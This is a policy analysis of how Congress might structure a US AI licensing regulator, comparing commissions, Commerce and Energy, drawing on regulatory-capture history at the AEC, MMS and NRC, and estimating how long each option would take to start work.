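A President who wants to change a commission's decision would have to persuade a majority of its members or replace them, and replacements would need the Senate's consent. This is slower and more visible than telling a Secretary to change a decision. But the President may not have to dismiss anyone, because commissioners who know they can lose their jobs may give way in private. In February 2025, Trump told independent agencies to submit their significant regulations for White House review. A company with influence at the White House could press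 the commission for approval through it, and a President in a dispute with a developer could press for a refusal.

Having members from both parties offers less protection than it used to. Both 2023 bills would allow three members from the President's party, and three members would make a quorum. A President could dismiss the other two, leave their seats empty and still have a working commission. Under the Warren-Graham bill, a majority of those present would decide, so two members could approve or refuse an application. Dissenting members can publish their reasons and alert Congress, but only while they remain in office.

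The Congressional Research Service suggests some ways for Congress to strengthen a commission without limiting dismissals. Congress could require a higher quorum, which would let the Senate stop the agency from acting by withholding consent to new members. It could also require a supermajority vote. On a five-member commission with at most three members from each party, requiring four votes would force the President's party to win over at least one other member. The Senate's control would be weaker under the Warren-Graham bill, which lets the President install an acting commissioner for up to 210 days if a seat is still empty 90 days after the first nomination.

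For AI, the effect of these rules would depend on what the law allows when the commission cannot act. If developers need a licence before training or release, a commission without a quorum would block every new model, and the industry would press the President and the Senate to fill the seats. If developers may proceed unless the commission objects, as under S. 5616, losing the quorum would let every model through. A President who opposed regulation could then disable the commission by dismissing three members and nominating nobody. Requiring four votes would have a similar effect, because two commissioners could prevent any objection. Congress would therefore have to combine strict voting rules with a requirement for prior approval, and let a single commissioner or senior official issue short-term emergency orders when the commission could not meet.

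Other safeguards do not require a commission. Congress can require any regulator to publish its standards, give reasons for its decisions and hear the developer's evidence, and it can let federal judges, who have life tenure, set aside decisions that break those rules. These protections would be as useful in Commerce as in a new agency, but most of them do not currently apply to Commerce's export-control decisions.

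## What happened when regulators also promoted their industries

Commerce and Energy both have reasons to want the AI industry to grow, while a new agency would oversee only that industry. Either situation could lead to regulatory capture, and the history of US nuclear power and offshore oil gives some evidence about which is more dangerous.

### How an industry gains influence

In the best-known theory of capture, the economist George Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something industries demand and politicians supply. A few companies with a lot at stake can easily agree to pay for lobbying and campaign donations, and can offer politicians jobs later. Consumers are too numerous to organise and often don't know what a rule costs them, as ProMarket (2021) explains. Stigler concluded that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for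 its benefit". He gave the example of states setting stricter weight limits for lorries where railways had more to lose from competition.

Companies also know more than their regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their ignorance of AI turn for advice to the dominant technology companies, which have an interest in the answer. Even an honest official who hears mainly from those companies' engineers may come to agree with them.

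Jobs and money can have a similar effect. An examiner who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to antagonise it, although an agency that never hired from the industry would struggle to find experts. Companies can lobby Congress to cut a strict regulator's budget. The leaders of an agency responsible for both safety and promotion can also move money from the first to the second.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, drew on interviews with 17 experts about how companies influence American AI policy. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues policymakers discussed, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Their opinions come from a small group interviewed when the country had no AI licensing agency to capture,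 so they are better evidence of how companies try to gain influence than of how well those efforts succeed.

Leading companies may also welcome strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The Conversable Economist (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug regulation, where the cost of proving a drug safe and effective favours large, established firms. Such a rule can still be worth having, since a licence that kept out a small developer with poor security would help the public as well as the leading companies.

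### What counts as proof

People often allege capture on thin evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer for the railways, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Later writers treated the letter as proof that the railways had captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter proves only what Olney expected to happen.

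They set a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused a good part of the move. Showing that a company gained from a decision isn't enough, since companies can also gain from mistakes or good policy.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this test exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, comes closest to meeting it, but they find gaps in the evidence even there. The strict test is sensible for judging an agency's past as a court would. But Congress has to design an AI regulator before anything has gone wrong, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

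Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation worse but still better than none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation or with a new agency. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. If they are right, AI companies' likely influence over a licensing agency calls for safeguards but is a poor reason to give up on licensing.

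In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging the public interest by what Congress intended when it passed a law. This test can miss problems at agencies that Congress told to promote an industry. Such an agency serves the public interest, by this test, when it favours the industry, even if safety suffers.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies, required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to develop weapons, encourage a nuclear industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that these duties were incompatible within one agency. Walker and Wellock were not entirely neutral, because they wrote as historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC as regulator. But they credit the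 AEC's staff with careful work and with imposing requirements that the industry opposed.

Much of the pressure to promote nuclear power came from rivalry with the Soviet Union. In 1953 an AEC commissioner warned of a "nuclear power race", much as American officials now warn of an AI race with China.

The conflict appeared within two years. In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, designed to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

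The AEC refused to give the advisers' report to Michigan's governor and offered it to its oversight committee in Congress only if the committee kept it confidential. In August the commissioners approved construction three to one. One commissioner in the majority admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before settling the safety questions, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

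In its defence, the AEC argued that the company still needed a second licence to operate the reactor. The reactor got that licence, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted, though without a serious release of radiation. A similar two-stage approach would be riskier for AI because a partly trained model may already have dangerous abilities and someone could steal it, whereas an unfinished reactor contains no fuel.

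In 1957 Congress made the safety advisers a permanent committee, ordered the AEC to publish their reports on licence applications and required public hearings. Congressional staff had considered separating regulation from promotion but advised against it, mainly because they expected a purely regulatory agency to have trouble finding qualified people. Critics of a new AI agency make the same objection today. It has some merit, but it helped prolong the AEC's conflict of interest for another 17 years.

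Demand for reactors then grew much faster than the AEC's ability to check them. Between 1965 and 1970, its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while their caseload rose by about 600 per cent, so each person had nearly five times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months in that time, and electricity companies complained bitterly.

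The most serious dispute concerned emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if it loses its normal supply. As reactors got larger, the AEC's experts realised that a melted core might break through the building meant to contain it, which made this system essential. Yet the AEC moved money from safety research on existing designs to the development of breeder reactors, over the objections of its safety advisers and regulatory staff.

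In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho tried emergency cooling on a model reactor with a core nine inches long, compared with 12 feet in a real one. About 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The results cast doubt on the calculations behind every licence, although the model differed too much from a real reactor to prove that the real system would fail.

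The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee. It issued interim safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. When the news came out, critics demanded that the AEC stop licensing reactors, and it had to hold hearings. These lasted 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. They led to small but important changes in the rules and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about them.

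These disputes are strong evidence that promotion damaged regulation, but they don't clearly meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. In the 1950s many electricity companies were hesitant about nuclear power, and the AEC urged them to invest. Congress had already told the AEC to promote nuclear power, so the industry didn't need to persuade the agency's leaders.

By 1974 both opponents and supporters of nuclear power wanted the Atomic Energy Commission split up. Opponents wanted a stricter regulator, while President Nixon, after the Arab oil embargo, wanted one that could license reactors faster. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), described the split partly as a response to criticism of a "basic conflict" between regulating and promoting the industry.

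President Ford signed the law in October 1974. The NRC took over regulation, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over development and the AEC's national laboratories. That agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

### What the split implies for Energy

The Energy Department descends from the part of the Atomic Energy Commission that Congress judged unfit to license reactors. If Congress let the department license AI while it also funded AI research and relied on developers as partners, Congress would recreate the combination of promotion and regulation that it broke up in 1974.

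Energy's recent return to regulating commercial reactor designs gives little support to the argument that the department has changed in 50 years. After an order from President Trump in 2025, Energy set up a pilot programme to approve experimental reactors from private companies, aiming to have at least three running by 4 July 2026. The department's Office of Nuclear Energy, which also supports the industry, runs the programme, and the NRC only advises. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the office had asked universities for volunteers to help speed up safety reviews.

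Energy also rewrote its safety rules and showed them to the ten companies in the pilot programme before the public knew they existed, according to Michigan Public (2026). The department published the rules a month after NPR revealed them. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the new rules greatly reduced security and environmental protection requirements. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* called the programme a way round the NRC's stricter licensing.

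In its favour, Energy has long overseen experimental reactors on government land, and a small test reactor contains far less radioactive material than a power station. It is also unclear whether the companies asked for weaker rules, since the deadline came from the President. But a President could set a similar deadline for AI, and the Energy Secretary would have little reason to resist it.

The AEC's laboratories have a better record than its leaders. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory, publicly argued that the radiation dose the AEC allowed would cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year if everyone in the country received it. Most specialists thought they greatly overstated the danger, but in 1971 the AEC proposed cutting permitted releases from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100. Other laboratory scientists shared some of the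 critics' doubts about the emergency cooling rules. The laboratories could thus produce unwelcome evidence, but problems arose when it reached leaders who wanted the technology to succeed. If Energy tests AI models, its examiners should be able to send their results directly to the licensing agency and to Congress.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a financial reason to favour its industry. The Interior Department created it in 1982 to manage offshore oil and gas. The agency leased seabed to companies, collected payments from them and policed their safety. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* notes that an earlier agency had neglected payment collection, which was one reason for creating the MMS.

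On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. According to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, the leaders of President Obama's commission on the spill said that regulators were "consistently outmatched" and that the Interior Department had put revenue before safety. *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well spill* (Snow, 2010) reported that officials brought in more experts from other agencies and the oil industry once it became clear that Interior's Minerals Management Service (MMS) lacked enough scientific knowledge to manage the response.

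Some of its inspectors were also too friendly with the companies. Interior's inspector general reported in 2010 that staff in a Louisiana office had accepted gifts from the industry. One inspector had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company.

It is harder to show that these conflicts caused the spill. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Christopher Carrigan argues that the service largely followed the wishes of elected politicians, who wanted more domestic oil. In 2001, President George W. Bush had ordered agencies to speed up energy projects. As with the AEC, political support for the industry may explain the regulator's weakness better than companies' secret influence does.

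Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the service had "three distinct and conflicting missions", as quoted by The Regulatory Review, and divided it within weeks of the explosion. One new office collected the money, and a single bureau handled both leasing and safety. The commission's leaders complained that the bureau's divisions still reported to the same senior official. In October 2011 Interior split the bureau into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, for leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. In the Interior Department's *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies*, an official cited the commission's findings to defend the reorganisation.

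The division lasted less than 15 years. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration but left revenue collection separate. The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, blames the spill mainly on operators' mistakes and describes the two bureaus as wasteful duplication. Companies certainly made serious mistakes, but a safety regulator's job is to catch them.

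Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), said the merger came from a long-standing interest in efficiency rather than pressure from oil companies. Congressional Democrats complained that it removed the "firewall" between development and safety, and noted that the administration also wanted to cut the two bureaus' staff by 20 per cent (Office of Rep. Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who had investigated offshore regulation after the spill also warned that the merger could harm safety.

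For AI, the legal form of the separation matters at least as much as the motive for the merger. One Interior Secretary divided the offshore agency by order, and another could largely reverse the change the same way. Moving the NRC's work back to Energy permanently would take an Act of Congress. A separate safety office inside Commerce would be about as easy to undo as the offshore split unless Congress wrote the separation into law.

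### Why separation was not enough

In March 1979, four years after the NRC was established, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misunderstood the problem and cut the emergency cooling water to a trickle. Separating regulation from promotion had not given the NRC a way to learn from reactor failures. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and warned the operators.

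After the accident, the NRC suspended new operating licences, tightened operator training, placed at least two inspectors at every plant site and created an office to study reports from the industry. An agency strongly captured by its industry would probably not have done this, although the accident, covered on national television, gave the NRC little choice.

The NRC was more accommodating at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor by the end of the year to look for cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through several inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed largely to spare the company expense, a finding that the NRC's chairman rejected. This case is closer to capture,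 as Carpenter and Moss define it, than the AEC's disputes were, because the company sought the delay.

Others accuse the NRC of blocking nuclear power. In a May 2025 order, President Trump complained that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, and told the agency to decide on applications within 18 months. The NRC is less responsible than this figure suggests, because electricity companies stopped ordering reactors in 1978. But stricter rules after Three Mile Island did raise costs. An agency blamed for accidents but not credited for cheap electricity also has a reason to be too cautious.

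Both criticisms can be true, because a regulator can be slow with new designs, which it understands poorly, and lenient with existing plants, whose owners it deals with every day. An AI regulator with both faults would hold up a new developer while approving the latest model from a familiar one.

The administration has since pushed the NRC back towards promotion. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that Trump's order directs the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. The NRC has proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). A bill in Congress would limit independent committee reviews of new reactors, the kind of check that exposed the AEC's problems in 1956 (Patteson 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*).

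Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, defends the agency's independence but says that rising demand for electricity requires faster licensing. Faster decisions would be harmless if the agency had enough experts, but one commissioner told senators in May that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59 (Bloomberg Law, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026). Congress's auditors also urged the NRC to ensure it has enough knowledgeable staff for licence reviews, and found that it had carried out none of the nine recommendations they had called priorities a year earlier (GAO, 2026).

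In 1996 Congress removed most of the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote air travel, but the agency still let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator with no promotional duties could become just as dependent on developers if it let them design and run most of the tests.

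### Capture in an industry of five companies

About five developers lead the AI industry, so they can organise easily. Each would get a large share of the benefit from a weaker rule, while the risk of a catastrophe would fall on everyone. The companies already help draft the rules, as Anthropic did with its confidential bill. A company may propose a good rule, so this doesn't prove capture, but Congress should compare such drafts with proposals from people who have no stake in the industry.

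The developers are also rivals, which gives a regulator some protection. One company may report another's violation or point out a flaw in its tests. The companies are less likely to disagree about rules that would slow all of them down, such as limits on training, so a regulator trying to prevent superintelligence would face a more united industry.

Secrecy makes the imbalance of information worse for AI than it was for nuclear power. Outside scientists could criticise the AEC's cooling rules using reports and published engineering knowledge, but outside researchers cannot examine an unreleased AI model without the developer's permission. The regulator could rely less on company information by giving several outside groups access to the models.

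Barring former examiners from working for any leading developer for two years would exclude them from most of the best-paid jobs in their field, and some people would never join the agency as a result. Congress could make the restriction easier to accept by continuing to pay former examiners for part of that time.

Fees can also make an agency dependent on the companies it licenses. If five developers each paid a fifth of an agency's $100 million annual budget, refusing to renew one licence could cost the agency $20 million. Congress could avoid this by setting the budget itself and charging developers for each year they apply or operate, whatever the agency decides.

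Groups outside the industry could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because teachers, doctors, lawyers and other groups whose work AI threatens could use the regulator to protect themselves. This is a good reason to keep a licensing agency's job narrow, because an agency that could refuse a model only for catastrophic risks would be of little use to a profession worried about competition.

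### One industry or many

Jonathan Macey's argument, that an agency with one industry is easiest to capture, favours Commerce over a new regulator. The older agencies allow a rough comparison of that danger with the danger of a promotional mission:

| | Promotes what it regulates | Little or no duty to promote |
|---|---|---|
| One main industry | AEC; MMS; Civil Aeronautics Board | NRC after 1974; Federal Aviation Administration after 1996 |
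| Many industries | Department of Agriculture, when it regulated pesticides | Environmental Protection Agency |

Congress told the Civil Aeronautics Board to encourage air transport, and in 40 years the board did not let a single new company join the major airlines. Carpenter and Moss consider the board the closest case to proven regulatory capture.

The Department of Agriculture is the most useful comparison for Commerce. It approved pesticides, which farmers wanted and chemical companies sold, and it was not a strict regulator even though it dealt with many kinds of business. In 1968 federal auditors found that it had not sought a prosecution under the pesticide law for 13 years, despite repeated violations. Congress and President Nixon let the new Environmental Protection Agency take over pesticide regulation in 1970, and the agency banned most uses of the pesticide DDT two years later.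 Public concern about pollution had also grown, so the transfer does not fully explain the change.

The agencies that promoted their industries did worse than the NRC, which regulated only one industry but imposed costly rules on it after Three Mile Island. This suggests that a promotional mission is a greater danger than having only one industry to regulate. However, a few well-known failures are not a fair sample of regulators, and these agencies all differed from one another in more than one way. Commerce has a promotional mission, and its many other industries would protect it from favoring AI developers only if some of them wanted those developers held back.

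Macey's argument is stronger against a new agency that nobody outside the industry watches. Congress could answer it by giving outsiders a formal part in licensing, including the right to see the reasons for an approval and challenge it in court. Otherwise, only the developer would have both a motive and a legal right to appeal, as would have been the case under S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, and the agency would learn to approve licences because it expected lawsuits only when it refused them.

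## How long each option would take to start work

A licensing law doesn't affect developers until an agency can apply it. Each bill's deadlines give the shortest wait Congress could expect, and the histories of other new agencies suggest how much longer it might be.

### Adding up the deadlines

Under S. 5616, the 2024 bill to create a review office in Commerce, the Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set up the office. The Under Secretary would have until day 365 to issue regulations and design the evaluation that developers must run. A review could take 90 days, and notice of the result could take another five. A developer that filed on day 365 would have an answer by day 460, about 15 months after enactment.

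That figure assumes that the developer needs no time to run the evaluation and that the office accepts the notice the same day, since the 90 days start at acceptance. If the office prohibited the model, the developer could use the second review and then appeal to the Secretary, which would extend the case to about day 645. If the Secretary used all 180 days at the start, the Under Secretary would have only 185 days left to write the evaluation, the scoring rubrics, the red-teaming standards, the customer checks for chip sellers and the regulations.

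S. 2938, the 2025 bill for compulsory testing at Energy, has the earliest deadline for testing. Energy would have to set up the programme by day 90 and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight by day 360. Licensing would require another law. If Congress passed that law the day it received the plan and copied the timetable of S. 5616, the first licence decision would come around day 820.

S. 2938 also has a gap at the start. Its ban on deployment has no start date, but developers can avoid the ban only by taking part in a programme that might not exist for 90 days. A court would probably excuse developers until the programme opened, though an added sentence in the bill could settle the point.

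The July FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would take effect immediately. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to complete rules on developers' safety frameworks, on the private verifiers and on which changes to a model count as substantial. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, counts these as three separate rulemakings. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks and register by day 365.

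Outside assessment would start much later. A very large developer must hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take a client. If that license were issued 180 days after enactment, the developer would have until day 545 to hire, and the first report could arrive six months later, about two years after enactment. The bill sets no deadline for licensing the first verifier, so a slow office could delay the whole system without missing a legal deadline.

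Even the power to issue emergency orders, which is available immediately, has weaknesses in its first months. The Secretary need only prepare a technical assessment before an order if the department has already published methods for one, so an early order could rest on very little analysis. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary, and a developer could challenge an order issued before anyone held that job. Because the Secretary can fill the job without Senate confirmation, the delay should be days rather than months.

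Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would be delayed for 18 months, until about day 550, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. When the sponsors released their outline, Rep. Don Beyer said Congress must act "swiftly" and also "get it right", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. An 18-month delay heavily favors the second aim. If the power to limit capability growth is also delayed, a developer could spend those 18 months automating its research without giving the Secretary clear grounds for an emergency order.

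| Proposal | Earliest power or activity | Main rules or plan due | First decision or assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | office by day 180 | day 365 | about day 460 |
| S. 2938 | testing programme by day 90 | plan by day 360 | no licence decision |
| July FRONTIER Act | emergency orders at once | day 180 | outside assessment by about day 727, if a verifier is licensed on day 180 |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | emergency orders almost at once | most measures at about day 550 | after about day 550 |

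Hashim and colleagues mention no start date for the MONITOR Act, though the date would matter more than in the other bills. If the approval requirement took effect before any private verifier was ready, developers could not lawfully release new advanced models. Delaying the requirement until verifiers were ready would let developers release models without approval in the meantime.

### How often agencies miss their dates

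Federal agencies often finish rules late. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that rewrote financial regulation, set hundreds of deadlines for rules. By July 2013, 279 of those deadlines had passed, and regulators had missed 172, or 62 per cent, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2013). Most of those regulators had existed for decades. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 16 major rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, and the quickest about one year.

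The 180 days in the July FRONTIER Act look especially doubtful, because the bill requires the usual public notice and comment. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant rule before the agency proposes it and another 90 before the agency makes it final. Executive-branch guidance suggests 60 days for public comments. Those steps could take 240 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer comments. The White House can finish sooner, and an agency can skip notice for "good cause", but courts read that exception narrowly.

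Commerce moved quickly to collect information from AI developers but took much longer to write a permanent rule. President Biden's order of October 2023 gave the department 90 days to start collecting reports on large training runs, and by the end of January 2024 the White House announced that developers were having to report. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security did not propose a permanent reporting rule until September 2024, and had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

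Deadlines are still worth having. The Dodd-Frank Act gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until 21 January 2013 to write its main mortgage rules, and the bureau issued the most important of them 11 days early. The same law required the bureau to collect data on lending to small businesses but set no deadline. The bureau issued that rule in March 2023, nearly 13 years after the law passed and only after campaigners had sued over the delay.

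### Three start-ups and what they inherited

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the closest precedent for a new regulator. President Obama signed the law creating it on 21 July 2010, and the bureau took over the consumer-protection work of seven existing agencies exactly a year later. It inherited rules, case files and some experienced staff, and had about 750 employees by the end of 2011. The Federal Reserve funded it, so it did not have to wait for Congress to pass a budget. Even with these advantages, it did not announce its first enforcement action, against the bank Capital One, until July 2012, almost two years after the law was signed.

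Until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a director, it could use the powers it had inherited over banks but not most of its new powers over payday lenders and other firms outside the banking system. Republican senators blocked Richard Cordray's nomination because they wanted changes to the bureau's design. President Obama appointed Cordray without Senate confirmation in January 2012, and the bureau began supervising firms outside the banking system the next day. The Senate confirmed Cordray in July 2013, three years after the law that created the bureau. In 2014 the Supreme Court invalidated other appointments Obama had made in the same way on the same day, but Cordray had already formally reaffirmed the bureau's earlier decisions.

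The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) moved much faster. President George W. Bush signed its founding law on 19 November 2001, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. The TSA took charge of airport screening within three months, mostly by taking over the airlines' contracts with private security firms. Its own screeners started work at Baltimore's airport 162 days after the signing, and by its one-year deadline the agency had placed more than 40,000 screeners at over 400 airports. Congress had let it issue urgent security rules without public notice and hire screeners outside the normal civil service system.

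As the TSA rushed to hire screeners, the cost of one recruitment contract rose from $104 million to $741 million. Many screeners began work before the government had finished checking their backgrounds, and the TSA later dismissed more than 1,000 people over what the checks found. An AI regulator would need to finish these checks before its examiners start work, since a single unsuitable examiner might be able to copy a model's weights. It would also need a few dozen rare specialists, whom mass recruitment would not find.

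Commerce's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, should have had the easiest start. It needed no statute, Senate vote or rules, and it began inside NIST, which already had laboratories and a personnel office. But Commerce took 98 days after announcing the institute to name its director, Elizabeth Kelly. The institute got its first agreements for access to models 302 days after the announcement. It published its first joint test of a frontier model with its British counterpart after 384 days, which is longer than S. 5616 would allow for writing all its rules.

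The delay is stronger evidence against voluntary access than against the testers. The test results appeared 82 days after the agreements, which would just fit within the 90-day reviews in S. 5616. A law requiring developers to cooperate could have removed much of the wait before the agreements, although the institute also had to recruit people during that time. Reviewing several models at once would be harder than publishing one report on a model already on sale.

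| | Took over | First visible result | Days from founding decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | staff, rules and powers of seven agencies | first enforcement action | 728 |
| TSA | aviation-security work from the Federal Aviation Administration; screening contracts | first federal screeners | 162 |
| AI Safety Institute | NIST's offices and support | first published joint test of a frontier model | 384 |

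These results were not equally hard to achieve, and three agencies are too few for a reliable average. Still, the comparison suggests that money and political urgency can make hiring fast, while a regulator that has to prove a case against a company needs more time.

### Where the time goes

The choice of agency affects some causes of delay much more than others.

An existing Secretary can act on the day a law takes effect. S. 5616 would lose this advantage because it assigns nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary, whom the Senate must confirm. The Senate took more than eight months to confirm Alan Estevez, President Biden's choice to run BIS, but confirmed Estevez's successor, Jeffrey Kessler, within two months of President Trump's return to office. In September 2025 the Senate also began confirming lower-ranking nominees in batches, which should shorten the wait. A five-member commission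 would need at least three confirmed members before it could decide anything. The general law on acting officials might not help, because it is unclear whether that law covers a post that nobody has ever held.

An existing department can also start some spending sooner. Congress often funds the government for months by extending the previous year's budget, usually on terms that forbid new programmes. During such a period, Commerce could expand CAISI's current work, while a new commission might have no money to spend. For the same reason, work could probably have started sooner under the June 2026 House draft, which would have funded CAISI, than under the July bill, which proposed a new office with no budget.

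Hiring and clearing staff takes longer. The government needs about 100 days on average to hire someone, and in 2024 a top-secret clearance took about another eight months. An examiner who went through both in turn would wait nearly a year to see classified results. Energy has its largest lead here because its national laboratories already employ cleared weapons specialists. CAISI has only a few experienced testers, and it lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano shortly before the July bill appeared. Commerce or a new agency could best shorten the wait by borrowing people who already have clearances, as S. 5616 would require.

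Setting up secure computers causes a similar delay. An agency has to buy the machines, find an approved building and have security officials inspect the system before it can load a developer's model weights. Energy could skip most of these steps if it reserved part of an existing classified system. Commerce or a new regulator could at first borrow computers from Energy or test models on the developers' premises.

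Commerce, Energy and a new regulator would each have to go through rulemaking first, unless Congress allowed temporary rules without prior notice. Commerce can already issue such rules under export-control law, but that exemption would not cover a new licensing statute.

All the candidates would also face lawsuits, and a new agency could attract more because opponents can challenge its design as well as its decisions. Payday lenders sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau over a rule it issued in October 2017, arguing among other things that the bureau's funding was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in May 2024, and the rule's limits on taking money from borrowers' accounts could not take effect until March 2025. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the 2026 ruling on dismissals, Congress would be unwise to give an AI commission any untested form of independence that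 developers could challenge to delay its rules.

| Cause of delay | Commerce | Energy | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a head | avoids it if the Secretary holds the powers | avoids it if the Secretary holds the powers | cannot avoid it without an interim head |
| Money | can start small | can start small | must wait for Congress or a transfer |
| Staff and clearances | has some testers; must borrow cleared specialists | has many cleared specialists; needs licensing officials | must borrow or transfer both |
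| Secure computing | must borrow most of it | has it, but other projects use it | must borrow it |
| Rulemaking | cannot avoid it | cannot avoid it | cannot avoid it |
| Lawsuits | over its decisions | over its decisions | over its decisions and its design |

### What AI could do by day 460

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow roughly 18-fold over the 460 days in S. 5616, which are about 15.1 months, or 4.2 doublings.

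If the trend held, models at the time of the first decision could handle tasks about 18 times as long as when the President signed the law. In November 2026, METR estimated that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. Eighteen times that is nearly 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Over the 18 months in the SAFE AI Act, task length would double five times, a 32-fold increase.

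This projection depends heavily on the assumption of a steady rate. In 2025 METR estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of only about 4.5 in 460 days. Progress could also speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

The calculation does not directly measure danger. A model that can work 18 times as long is not 18 times as likely to help with a weapon or escape control. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks that a computer can check, and a model that succeeds half the time would still be unreliable at many jobs. But the ability to work independently for longer is relevant to cyberattacks and automated AI research, so examiners would have to expect a model quite different from the one Congress had in mind. An evaluation designed in the first months could be too easy by the time a developer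 had to run it. Congress should therefore let the agency replace its tests without repeating the full rulemaking each time.

### Starting before the regulator is ready

Congress could shorten the dangerous period by immediately giving an existing office the simplest tasks. Collecting notices of planned training runs takes little more than a form, a secure mailbox and a few people to read the notices, and Commerce met a 90-day schedule for something similar in 2024. Chip sellers and data centres could report large customers on the same timetable. Officials would then have a list of the developers capable of approaching superintelligence long before any examiner was ready to test a model.

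Emergency orders are the other power that can start immediately. Commerce was able to act against Anthropic within days in June 2026 because the law, the officials and the penalties already existed. A temporary power under a new statute could be nearly as fast and much fairer, provided the developer learned the reasons and got a prompt hearing. Congress could require a short written assessment from CAISI or a national laboratory with every order, to avoid the weak analysis that the July FRONTIER Act would permit in its first months.

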